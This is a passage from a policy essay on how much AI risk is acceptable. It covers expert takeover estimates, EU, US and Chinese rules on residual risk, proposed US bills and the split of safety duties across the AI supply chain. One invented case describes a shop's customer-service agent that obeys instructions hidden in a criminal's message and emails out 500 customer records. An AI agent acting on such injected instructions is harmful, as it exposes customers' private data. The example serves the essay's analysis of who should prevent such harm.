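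These people are not all estimating the same event. A takeover might not kill everyone, and "doom" has no fixed meaning. No one can check the estimates against a record of similar cases, as an insurer would for house fires. Expertise in building AI also doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects on the world.

Even so, imprecise estimates can be useful when they are far from the limit. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, which is a million times Russell's limit. If Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times over the limit. To show that AI meets Russell's standard, a developer would therefore need evidence that these experts overestimate the risk by a factor of about a million.

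### The cost of waiting

The best reply to such strict limits is that delay would also lead to deaths. If AI would eventually bring medical advances that save a million lives a year, each year of delay would lose a million lives. With 8 billion people alive, a year of delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% could therefore justify a year of delay if it removed more than one eight-hundredth of that risk, while someone who puts the risk at 1 in a million could not justify any delay.

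A delay reduces risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. If one company waits while its rivals continue, the delay may help little or even do harm.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people now alive and supposes that AI far beyond human ability could greatly extend their lives. Without it, they will all die anyway. He therefore compares building it to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, which a sensible patient might accept even at quite high odds of dying from it. His argument depends heavily on whether AI could extend life that much, and on leaving out everyone not yet born. The comparison also omits the patient's consent, which is what makes surgery acceptable. A 70-year-old with heart disease and the parent of a newborn might reasonably choose differently, but a single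 decision would apply to both.

### Restriction and power

Altman's other reply is that restricting AI would concentrate power. He told Politico that things could "go horribly wrong" if people were shut out of the benefits and of control over their future. This danger is real, because a company or government that alone controlled the most capable AI could dominate everyone else without the system ever malfunctioning, and no safety test would detect the problem.

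This is a strong argument against giving one laboratory a monopoly. It is a weaker one against safety rules that apply to every laboratory, although costly rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply. Wide access to a chatbot doesn't spread much power, because a company like OpenAI can change its model, raise the price or close an account without a vote by its users.

Publishing a model's weights would spread power more widely, because nobody could take the model back. But anyone could then remove its safeguards, and Sunil reports that Altman warns of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from rivals' open-source models. So he too thinks some access is too dangerous, and his appeal to agency isn't enough to decide which access to allow.

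### Earlier technologies

Defenders of AI also point out that no earlier technology had everyone's consent. Nobody held a vote before cars or power lines spread, for example. This is a good reason not to demand unanimity for AI, but it does not show that companies may decide alone. As cars spread, governments added speed limits, driving tests and compulsory insurance, and people who disliked the result could campaign to change it.

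Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it made engines run better. Drivers benefited, while children living near busy roads breathed in a metal that damages the brain. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Society could still correct the mistake after a century because most people had survived it, but an extinction would leave nobody to correct it. The history of cars and petrol can therefore support accepting some of AI's ordinary harms, but not risking everyone's life.

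## What remaining risk the law permits

The EU, the United States and China all allow companies to sell AI systems that may hurt people. The EU bans a few uses, but none of the three generally requires zero risk. Their rules differ in how they describe the risk they permit, who decides whether a system is within the limit, and what happens when the evidence is unclear.

### Uses that the EU forbids

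Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to zero tolerance, because it bans certain uses of AI whatever their benefits. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may build a face database by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet, or sell or use a system that scores people on their social behaviour and penalises them for it in unrelated parts of life. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, one on systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and the other on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

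A developer can't defend a banned system by showing that it rarely harms anyone. Some bans have exceptions. Employers may use AI to infer workers' emotions only for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live facial recognition in public only in a few situations, such as a search for a missing person. A ban also can't prevent all harm, because people can break the law with a model they have already downloaded.

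### "Judged to be acceptable"

The Act classes some other systems as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants and AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts. It allows these systems to carry residual risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, orders safeguards much as Guide 51 does. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be at a level that "is judged to be acceptable".

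The separate test for overall risk matters because small risks add up. If a medical chatbot had ten hazards and each sent 1 user in 100,000 to hospital, a provider might accept each one and still reject the total of 1 in 10,000.

Article 9 doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, and it also certifies its own compliance for most of the standalone systems on the Act's high-risk list. An outside body checks some products before sale, and national authorities can later order a provider to correct or withdraw a system.

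Article 9 does not give a number for the permitted risk either. It requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a provider has to choose its threshold before it sees the results. The provider of an insulin chatbot might allow a dangerous answer to 1 question in 1,000 and, by the rule of three, support that with 3,000 test answers, none of them dangerous. A less careful provider might allow 1 in 50 and need only 150 such answers. Both would have set a threshold in advance, so an authority that thought 1 in 50 too lax would have to argue that this threshold was not appropriate to the chatbot's purpose.

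The Act also does not make clear how much a provider must spend on reducing risk. Unlike Britain's ALARP test, "technically feasible" sets no limit on cost, so on a literal reading a provider would have to make any design change that engineers could carry out. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's proposal unworkable and supported amendments that would have made providers consider reasonableness, costs and benefits. In the final text, Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, but it still has no rule for comparing costs with benefits.

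Technical standards may settle some of these questions. Authorities presume that a provider complies with the Act if it follows a standard that the EU has recognised for the purpose. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* discusses this role and argues that further official guidance will also be needed. But the standards may not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the level to them.

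No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. The first high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the EU delayed the rules partly so that the standards could be ready first.

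### The EU's Code of Practice, step by step

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The EU's Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements.

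METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code's safety chapter into a sample document for an imaginary developer. The developer works through these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks of its model. The list must always include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk, it defines tiers according to what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not reached.
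3. It describes the safeguards that each tier requires.
4. It tests the model, checks how well the safeguards work, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty.
5. It decides whether each risk, and the risk overall, is acceptable.
6. If the answer is yes, it may go ahead. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risk again.

One of METR's sample tiers for cyberattacks begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities.

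The safety margin can change whether a model falls within the tier. For example, a new model might solve five-hour challenges half of the time in tests, which puts it below the tier. If users of earlier models built better tools that, within months, doubled the length of the challenges those models could solve, a careful developer would treat the new model as capable of ten-hour challenges and apply the tier's safeguards from the start.

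The Code requires a developer to have acceptance criteria, justify them and act on them, which is more than most companies' own frameworks did in 2025. But the developer still draws up the tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. METR warns that the safeguards in its sample document may be too weak for their tiers, and says it does not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could submit a similar document and declare its risks acceptable. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would then have to decide whether to object. It has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

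### Numbers in American law

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary US federal guidance, lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance and warns against trying to eliminate all risk. But where catastrophic risks are present, it says organisations should stop development and deployment until they can manage those risks. Organisations decide for themselves whether they have reached that point.

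California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

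These figures specify how bad the harm must be, but not how likely. A 1 in 2 chance of an accident that killed 49 people and injured nobody else would fall outside the definition, although it amounts to more than 24 deaths on average. A 1 in a million chance of one that killed 60 might fall inside, depending on how a court read "material". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that all current US bills on frontier AI use similarly high thresholds for deaths and damage, while the EU also covers harms to society such as large-scale manipulation.

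Harm can also build up without any single disaster. If a model helped criminals commit 10,000 separate frauds worth $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each fraud would be far below California's threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that New York's law also counts only harm from a single incident, whereas a federal draft from earlier in 2026 had no such restriction.

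SB 53 doesn't forbid developers from releasing a model that carries a catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, follow it, report serious incidents, and avoid making materially false statements about the risk. The limit is therefore whatever the developer has written into its own framework. However, the law restricts how developers compare their models with what is already available, as they like to do. When assessing risk, they may disregard information that people could find elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another company's AI model.

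New York nearly went further than California. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Courts could have applied that standard to the risk itself, much as British courts apply ALARP. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The final version takes effect in January 2027 without the prohibition. Illinois has also passed a law that requires developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

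### The White House agreement

At the end of September 2026, executives from leading AI companies signed an agreement at the White House to establish voluntary standards, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The Trump administration had reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models in August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this framework is voluntary in name only.

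A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to ignore such an arrangement. The White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But if officials are in effect licensing models under an unpublished framework, the public can't find out how much risk those officials accept. A developer whose model is rejected would also have no published standard to cite in its defence.

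### China's grades and pass marks

In September 2025, China's regulators published version 2.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. Ziosi and colleagues list it with the EU's and NIST's documents as one of several regional efforts to improve the management of frontier AI risk. The framework grades risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how capable it is. It treats loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction as serious dangers, but doesn't state an acceptable probability for either.

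China's binding rules concentrate on content. Before launching a public chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under the accompanying technical standard, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

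A chatbot could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and pass. Many of the tests concern political material that the Chinese state forbids, so a high score does not prove that a model is safe in the usual sense. The standard does show that a regulator can set a numerical limit on something testers can count, such as bad answers, but the probability of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate.

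### Who has to prove what

Congress has not passed any of the 2026 proposals on frontier AI. They differ most in what it would take to keep a dangerous model off the market, and the list below runs from the weakest power to the strongest:

- OpenAI proposed that a federal testing centre, CAISI, evaluate every frontier model before release. As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline.
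- Under a bill that Anthropic circulated in October, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, licensed private verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, explains that the Commerce Department would intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk.
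- Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval.

Even under the FRONTIER Act, developers would set their own risk thresholds. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the July bill "a visibility bill at heart". Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

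The clearest contrast is between the MONITOR Act and Anthropic's bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that under Anthropic's bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. Anthropic's chief executive had proposed a regulator that could block releases, so the company's bill gave the government less power than he had recommended.

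Who has to prove the case may not matter much when the evidence is clear, but it determines the outcome when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose regulators can't tell whether any of 100 models is too dangerous, and two of them are. If developers must prove safety, all 100 have to wait, including 98 that would have done no serious harm. If the government must prove danger, all 100 go on sale. Requiring developers to prove safety is better if one dangerous release does more than 49 times as much harm as one needless delay. That is easily true of a model that could help cause a pandemic, but not of one whose worst failure is a bad translation.

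The developer also knows more about its model than anyone else. Requiring it to prove that the model is safe gives it a reason to run more tests and hand over the results. If the government has to prove that the model is dangerous, it must first get the evidence from the company it is trying to stop.

Anthropic, however, has a reasonable concern that an official who can withhold approval could use that power to punish a company for its politics. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". A court protects against such abuse but may be slow. Congress could guard against both abuse and delay by letting the government halt a model at once and giving the developer a quick appeal to a court. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

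### One model under three sets of rules

An invented case shows how much these differences matter. A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a large model that can solve eight-hour hacking challenges half the time. Its staff estimate that, with safeguards in place, the model adds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a single cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage, and they can't narrow that range.

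In the EU, the developer has signed the Code of Practice, and the model reaches a risk tier in its framework. The developer checks users' identities, tightens security and adds a safety margin. It decides that the risk is acceptable, sends its report to the AI Office and releases the model without waiting for approval. The AI Office may later disagree, in which case it can demand more safeguards, have the model withdrawn, or fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which here is $60 million. (A company that builds the model into a high-risk product will have duties of its own under Article 9.)

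In California, the danger is severe enough to count as catastrophic, so the developer must publish a summary of its assessment. It may then release the model, even if the chance of an attack is 1 in 10, as long as its framework allows this and the developer tells the truth. If the developer breaks its framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the developer's revenue.

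Under the MONITOR Act, the model would stay off the American market until the developer obtained approval. Hashim and colleagues explain that independent organisations would test it. However, more tests might not narrow the risk estimate. If the regulator's limit were 1 in 10,000, the evidence would not show whether the model met it, and the developer would have to keep waiting, restrict the model or improve its safeguards. Someone would still have to choose that limit, but it would be the government instead of the company.

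### Can "acceptable" work without a number?

Critics object that a law with no numerical limit on risk lets companies judge for themselves how much is acceptable. The invented developer, for example, could call its risk acceptable in the EU and California without saying whether it would have accepted ten times as much. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other civil society groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations.

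Defenders of the current rules can reply that a fixed number would be premature, because nobody can measure such small probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, and they list setting risk criteria and deciding whether to accept a risk among the field's open problems. If a law set the limit at 1 in 10,000, the invented developer could pass by submitting an estimate from the favourable end of its range, so it would still be assessing itself, but with a figure that looked more precise.

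This reply is a good argument against relying on a number alone, but it doesn't justify letting the company judge whether its own risk is acceptable. ALARP has no fixed number for "gross disproportion" either, but inspectors and courts apply the test, so the company doesn't make the final decision. An AI regulator could review claims of acceptable risk in the same way.

Private verifiers could do it too, if they were independent enough. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome audits" under Anthropic's bill, which had no licensing or standards for evaluators. Licensing would help, but a verifier that depends on a developer for its next contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

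Regulators could also set numerical standards for whatever testers can measure, as China does for chatbot answers. They could require a filter to stop a set share of known attacks, or a security team to respond to an alarm within a set time. For the chance of a catastrophe, they could require developers to publish a range and explain what would change it. Regulators would have to decide whether to judge a model by the middle of its range or the top. The invented model would fail a limit of 1 in 10,000 if they used the top.

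## Who is expected to prevent harm

Even when a regulator and a company agree on how much risk is acceptable, somebody has to do the daily work of keeping the risk that low. Developers, deployers, users, civil society and governments each do part of it, and people often call this arrangement "shared responsibility". The phrase can mean three different things:

- a duty to prevent harm, which applies before anything goes wrong,
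- blame, which people assign afterwards to those who failed in a duty, and
- a duty to repair, which includes fixing the system and compensating the victim.

The duty to prevent harm, the blame for it and the legal liability can fall on different people. Suppose a nurse approves a dangerous answer from an insulin chatbot because her manager gave her ten seconds to check each one. The nurse had a duty to check, but most people would put much of the blame on the manager, and the hospital would probably have to pay the family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that people often confuse responsibility with legal liability, and so overlook everything about responsibility except who has to pay.

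A developer and a deployer can split compensation for a harm, with one paying 60% and the other 40%, but they can't split the duty to prevent it that way. Each has the full duty, just as two lifeguards told to watch the same pool must both watch it the whole time.

### The problem of many hands

Sharing a duty can leave nobody answerable for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

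In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He rejects several common excuses, including "If I don't do it, someone else will." If that excused one person, it would excuse all the others too, and no one would be responsible. AI developers use similar reasoning when they point out that rivals already sell equally dangerous models.

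Ignorance is also a poor excuse if it comes from negligence. Thompson gives the example of an oil company whose drilling crew skips a safety procedure. The executive is still responsible if he should have known that crews under pressure to finish quickly were likely to make such mistakes, even if he did not foresee that this crew would.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996 and returned to it with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). Different teams choose the data for a machine learning system, train it, test it and monitor it in use. They often start from a model that another company built, which was also the work of many people. According to interviews by Widder and Nafus, cited in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), engineers tend to take responsibility only for the parts they control and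 may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think that tracing harm back through these stages is a solvable technical problem.

They also discuss a second barrier to accountability, the habit of treating errors as inevitable. In one of their examples, a system for detecting skin cancer has an expected accuracy of 94%. As long as it performs that well, its developers can say they expected the mistakes. But if accuracy falls to 85% because clinics start using a different camera, the developers may still blame the statistical nature of machine learning when they should have checked whether the system worked with the new camera. The claim that AI cannot be risk-free can be misused in the same way. It may explain why some errors remain, but it doesn't excuse an error that somebody could have prevented.

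### Knowledge, power and incentive

Giving a party a duty prevents harm only if the party can carry it out and has a reason to. Three questions can therefore test any division of duties:

1. Does the party know about the danger, or could it find out at a reasonable cost?
2. Does it have the power to make the harm less likely or less severe?
3. Does it lose something if it fails to act?

The first two questions correspond to Thompson's excuses of ignorance and compulsion. The third matters because a party can know about a danger, be able to stop it, and still find it cheaper to do nothing. If the answer to any question is no, a government can supply what is missing, for example by requiring disclosure or imposing fines, or give the duty to someone else.

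*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on who should address 24 risks from AI and who was most exposed to them. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. For nearly every risk, they gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and they rated governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly. Members of the public affected by AI received only 2 or 3 on most risks. The experts rated the public and users 4 or 5 for vulnerability, and developers typically 3 or 4.

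Saeri and colleagues describe this mismatch as a form of moral hazard, in which those who can reduce a risk bear too few of its consequences. They point out that the public is also more exposed than engineers to plane crashes and nuclear accidents, but in those industries mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give engineers a strong incentive to prevent such accidents. For AI, these mechanisms are new or absent. The ratings record the opinions of people who study AI, so they are better evidence of what experts expect than of which division of duties would work best.

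The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* is a database of 2,206 proposed measures for reducing risk, classified by who should carry them out, at what stage and against which risk. The measures come from 47 frameworks published between 2018 and 2026. The researchers screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts to suggest further documents. They used language models to classify the measures and checked the results against human reviewers.

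Counting these measures by actor shows whom the frameworks address most often, but not who has the most work, because one measure may be keeping a list of known risks and another may be protecting a model from theft by a hostile state. The researchers also excluded documents about a single sector, so the database omits guidance written only for hospitals or banks, most of which are deployers. Their earlier survey, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), found that frameworks use terms such as "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for work by different actors. The database records what people have proposed, so it doesn't show what organisations do or whether it helps.

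### Developers and their usage policies

Developers know most about their models and have the most power to change them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that a systematic flaw in a model reaches every product built on it at once, unless something downstream catches it. A correction to the model can spread just as widely, so it makes sense for developers to do the basic testing and build in safeguards against dangers common to many uses.

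Developers pass other duties to their customers through usage policies, which state what people may do with a model and on what conditions. Under Anthropic's September 2025 policy, for example, businesses that used Claude to give consumers medical or legal advice had to have a qualified professional review the advice first and had to disclose that they were using AI. Under such a rule, the hospital with the insulin chatbot, not the developer, would have to provide a nurse to review the advice.

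That division makes sense because the hospital, unlike the developer, has nurses, but it depends on the hospital knowing about the rule and the developer enforcing it. Writing a policy takes a developer almost no effort, and a ban on fraud will not stop a fraudster from signing up. A usage policy prevents harm only to the extent that the developer looks for violations and closes accounts.

How far a developer can prevent harm depends on how it releases the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that developers who publish a model's weights may use different safeguards from those who keep the model on their own computers and let customers connect to it. A developer that runs the model itself can screen requests and block customers, but it can't do either for copies that other people run from published weights.

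### Deployers and the EU's supply-chain rules

Deployers know the setting in which an AI system is used. A hospital knows which patients use its chatbot and whether a nurse is on duty at night, and it decides what information the chatbot can access and what it can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* therefore recommends that deployers assess the risks of particular uses rather than risks to society as a whole. A hospital has no way to estimate whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

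The EU's AI Act divides duties for high-risk systems in a similar way. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* says deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious problems. The EU has postponed these duties along with the provider's. Some deployers don't yet realise they will have any duties, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by an adviser to such companies, describes the common belief that compliance is "the vendor's job".

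Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer also takes on the much heavier duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. A company that bought a general-purpose assistant to write emails and then used it to rank job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system.

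The original provider would no longer be responsible under the Act for that version, but would have to help the new provider. Under a 2026 amendment, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This is a good rule by the test of knowledge, power and incentive, because it gives the new provider the knowledge it needs to carry out its duties.

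However, the original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception protects providers from having to assist everyone who misuses their products, but it also lets them avoid the duty by adding a sentence to their terms, even if they know that customers ignore it. The company ranking job applicants would then have all of a provider's duties without much of the information it needs to perform them.

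Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on what information and technical access they will give. A large bank may get good terms this way, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever a developer offers. Norhashim, reporting on a discussion among companies, officials and academics in Singapore, notes that banks already negotiate with developers because regulators hold them directly liable for failures.

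Separate rules apply to a company that modifies a general-purpose model rather than changing what a system is for. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 9 × 10^24 operations, the company could use up to 3 × 10^24. This threshold spares small companies that make minor changes, but computing power is a poor measure of danger, because someone can remove many of a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount.

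Even a conscientious deployer may not know which risks to guard against. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: a supplier may keep a risk confidential, it may not know that it has created one, or the risk may appear only when two suppliers' products work together. Disclosure rules help with the first problem. The other two call for testing the finished product, which the deployer is usually best placed to do.

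### What users can check

Users have a strong incentive to avoid harm to themselves, but they usually know little about the system and have little power over it. Companies often ask a lot of them anyway in their terms of service. In its December 2024 terms, for example, OpenAI told users to check answers for accuracy and not to rely on them as a sole source of truth.

Some users can easily check a chatbot's output. A person who asks it to shorten her own letter can see whether it has changed the meaning, and a programmer can run the code it writes. But a parent asks about insulin because he doesn't know the answer, and if he has never heard of insulin stacking, he can't tell that a warning about it is missing. Checking also takes time. If asking a chatbot saves a person five minutes but verifying the answer takes ten, she saves time only if she skips the check.

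It is reasonable to expect users to give honest information, follow clear warnings, and keep passwords and other people's private details out of a chat. But they can't inspect training data or find out which databases an assistant can open. One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues warned that making affected people responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Malicious users, by contrast, know what they are doing and could stop, but terms of service give them no incentive to do so.

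### Civil society's borrowed access

Outside evaluators, researchers, journalists and campaigners can find dangers that companies have missed or would prefer not to discuss. METR, for example, showed that the attack on Hugging Face was far larger than previously reported, and it has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments. Such groups have a good incentive to look for faults because their reputations depend on finding them. But they can't order a company to fix anything, and most of what they know about unreleased models comes from the companies they examine.

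Funding can weaken that incentive, as it could for private verifiers that depend on developers for contracts. An evaluator funded by donations avoids this problem but may have few staff, and its donors have their own interests. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free use of their models.

Developers' terms may also forbid independent researchers to carry out the attacks that a good safety test requires. In 2024 a group of researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue them or close their accounts for safety research done in good faith. Companies have a fair reason to hesitate, since an attacker can claim to be a researcher, but they can address this by registering researchers in advance and giving them separate accounts.

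Incident databases collect reports of harm so that other organisations can avoid repeating it. The AI Incident Database, which has been public since 2020, relies heavily on news stories, so it is more likely to include a chatbot's spectacular failure than a hundred wrongly rejected loan applications. It also can't show how often a system fails, because it doesn't record how many times the system worked.

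Employees sometimes know about a danger long before anyone outside the company, but they can lose their jobs for speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. California's SB 53 now protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

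### Governments

Only governments can require every developer in a country to take the same precaution. This power matters because a developer that spends more on safety than its rivals pays the full cost, while the public gets most of the benefit. Saeri and colleagues call this a collective-action problem and list regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency requirements as possible remedies.

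Governments often know too little about AI models and depend on what companies tell them. Testing bodies such as Britain's AISI reduce this dependence by employing specialists who can examine the models themselves. Standards bodies can turn the specialists' findings into precautions that smaller companies can follow, and regulators can fine those that don't.

Governments also have mixed incentives. Voters may punish a government for a disaster, but ministers also want investment from AI companies, and government departments use those companies' products. A national regulator has little reason to consider harm to people abroad, even though a model built in one country can be used to attack another.

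### One data leak, five parties

An invented case shows how these duties fit together. An online furniture shop uses a developer's model to build a customer-service agent that can look up orders and send emails. The shop gives the agent access to every customer's record. A criminal sends a message with hidden instructions to email him 500 records, and the agent sends them.

The developer knew that its model sometimes follows instructions hidden in a message. Suppose criminals send the shop 1,000 such messages a year, 1 in 100 works, and the shop loses 5,000 records a year as a result. If the developer trained the model so that only 1 in 1,000 worked, the shop would lose 500. The developer should also have told the shop how often the attack succeeds.

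The shop could have prevented the leak by letting the agent open only the logged-in customer's records. The model might still have obeyed the criminal, but it would have had nobody else's data to send. The shop had the power to do this and could easily have learned that it was necessary. It could also have required staff to approve any email containing more than one customer's details, and set an alarm for unusual searches.

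The customers could have done almost nothing to prevent the harm, since they didn't know what the agent had access to and had to give an address to have a sofa delivered. The terms of service almost certainly prohibited the criminal's message, but the prohibition made no difference.

A security researcher might have found the flaw first, but only if the shop had permitted security testing and provided somewhere to report the results, as many software companies do. After the leak, an entry in an incident database could prompt other shops to check what their own agents can open.

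The government's most useful rules here come from data protection law, which in the EU requires the shop to keep personal data secure and normally to report a leak to the regulator within 72 hours. The AI Act adds less. According to CMS's *EU AI Act transparency real world examples*, a chatbot that handles customer queries must display a notice that it is an AI system. The notice is useful but would not have stopped the leak. The Act's rules on human oversight would not normally apply, because ordinary customer service isn't on its high-risk list. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the shop could become the provider of a high-risk system.

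The shop made the worst mistake, but the developer could prevent more harm. Suppose 10,000 similar shops use the model, and 1,000 of them leave all their records open and together lose 5 million records a year. Better training by the developer would reduce that to 500,000, while the furniture shop can save only its own 5,000.

### Does sharing responsibility let developers off?

Critics can argue that "shared responsibility" lets developers keep the profits from a model while deployers and users deal with the harm. Parts of the current arrangement support this argument. A developer can forbid a dangerous use in its usage policy while making little effort to detect it, and can free itself from Article 25's duty to help a new provider by including a sentence in its terms.

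Developers can reply that they don't see most uses and couldn't judge them all if they did. The furniture shop's developer couldn't see the customer database and never decided who could open it. A developer held responsible for every customer's mistakes might serve only large companies, or watch its customers' data more closely than they would like.

The participants in Norhashim's roundtable discussed whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials, which has limited liability for what others make, or a manufacturer of components. They thought the answer depended on how many important design choices the developer makes and whether only it knows the product's flaws. By that standard, the developer of a leading closed model is a component manufacturer, because it decides how the model behaves and keeps most of the details secret. Another comparison was with a university, which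 doesn't answer for what its graduates do. That comparison fails in an important way because a model, unlike a graduate, can't answer for its own actions.

The developers' reply is therefore right about the details of each use but not about predictable patterns. Like Thompson's oil executive, a developer doesn't need to know which shop will give its agent too much access. It knows that some will, and it can make limited access the default. A developer that publishes its model's weights has chosen to give up control, so it should consider how people are likely to use them before it releases them. None of this reduces the shop's duty to restrict the agent.

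The reply fails when developers use their own models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) explains that companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. During internal use, the company is developer, deployer and user at once, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

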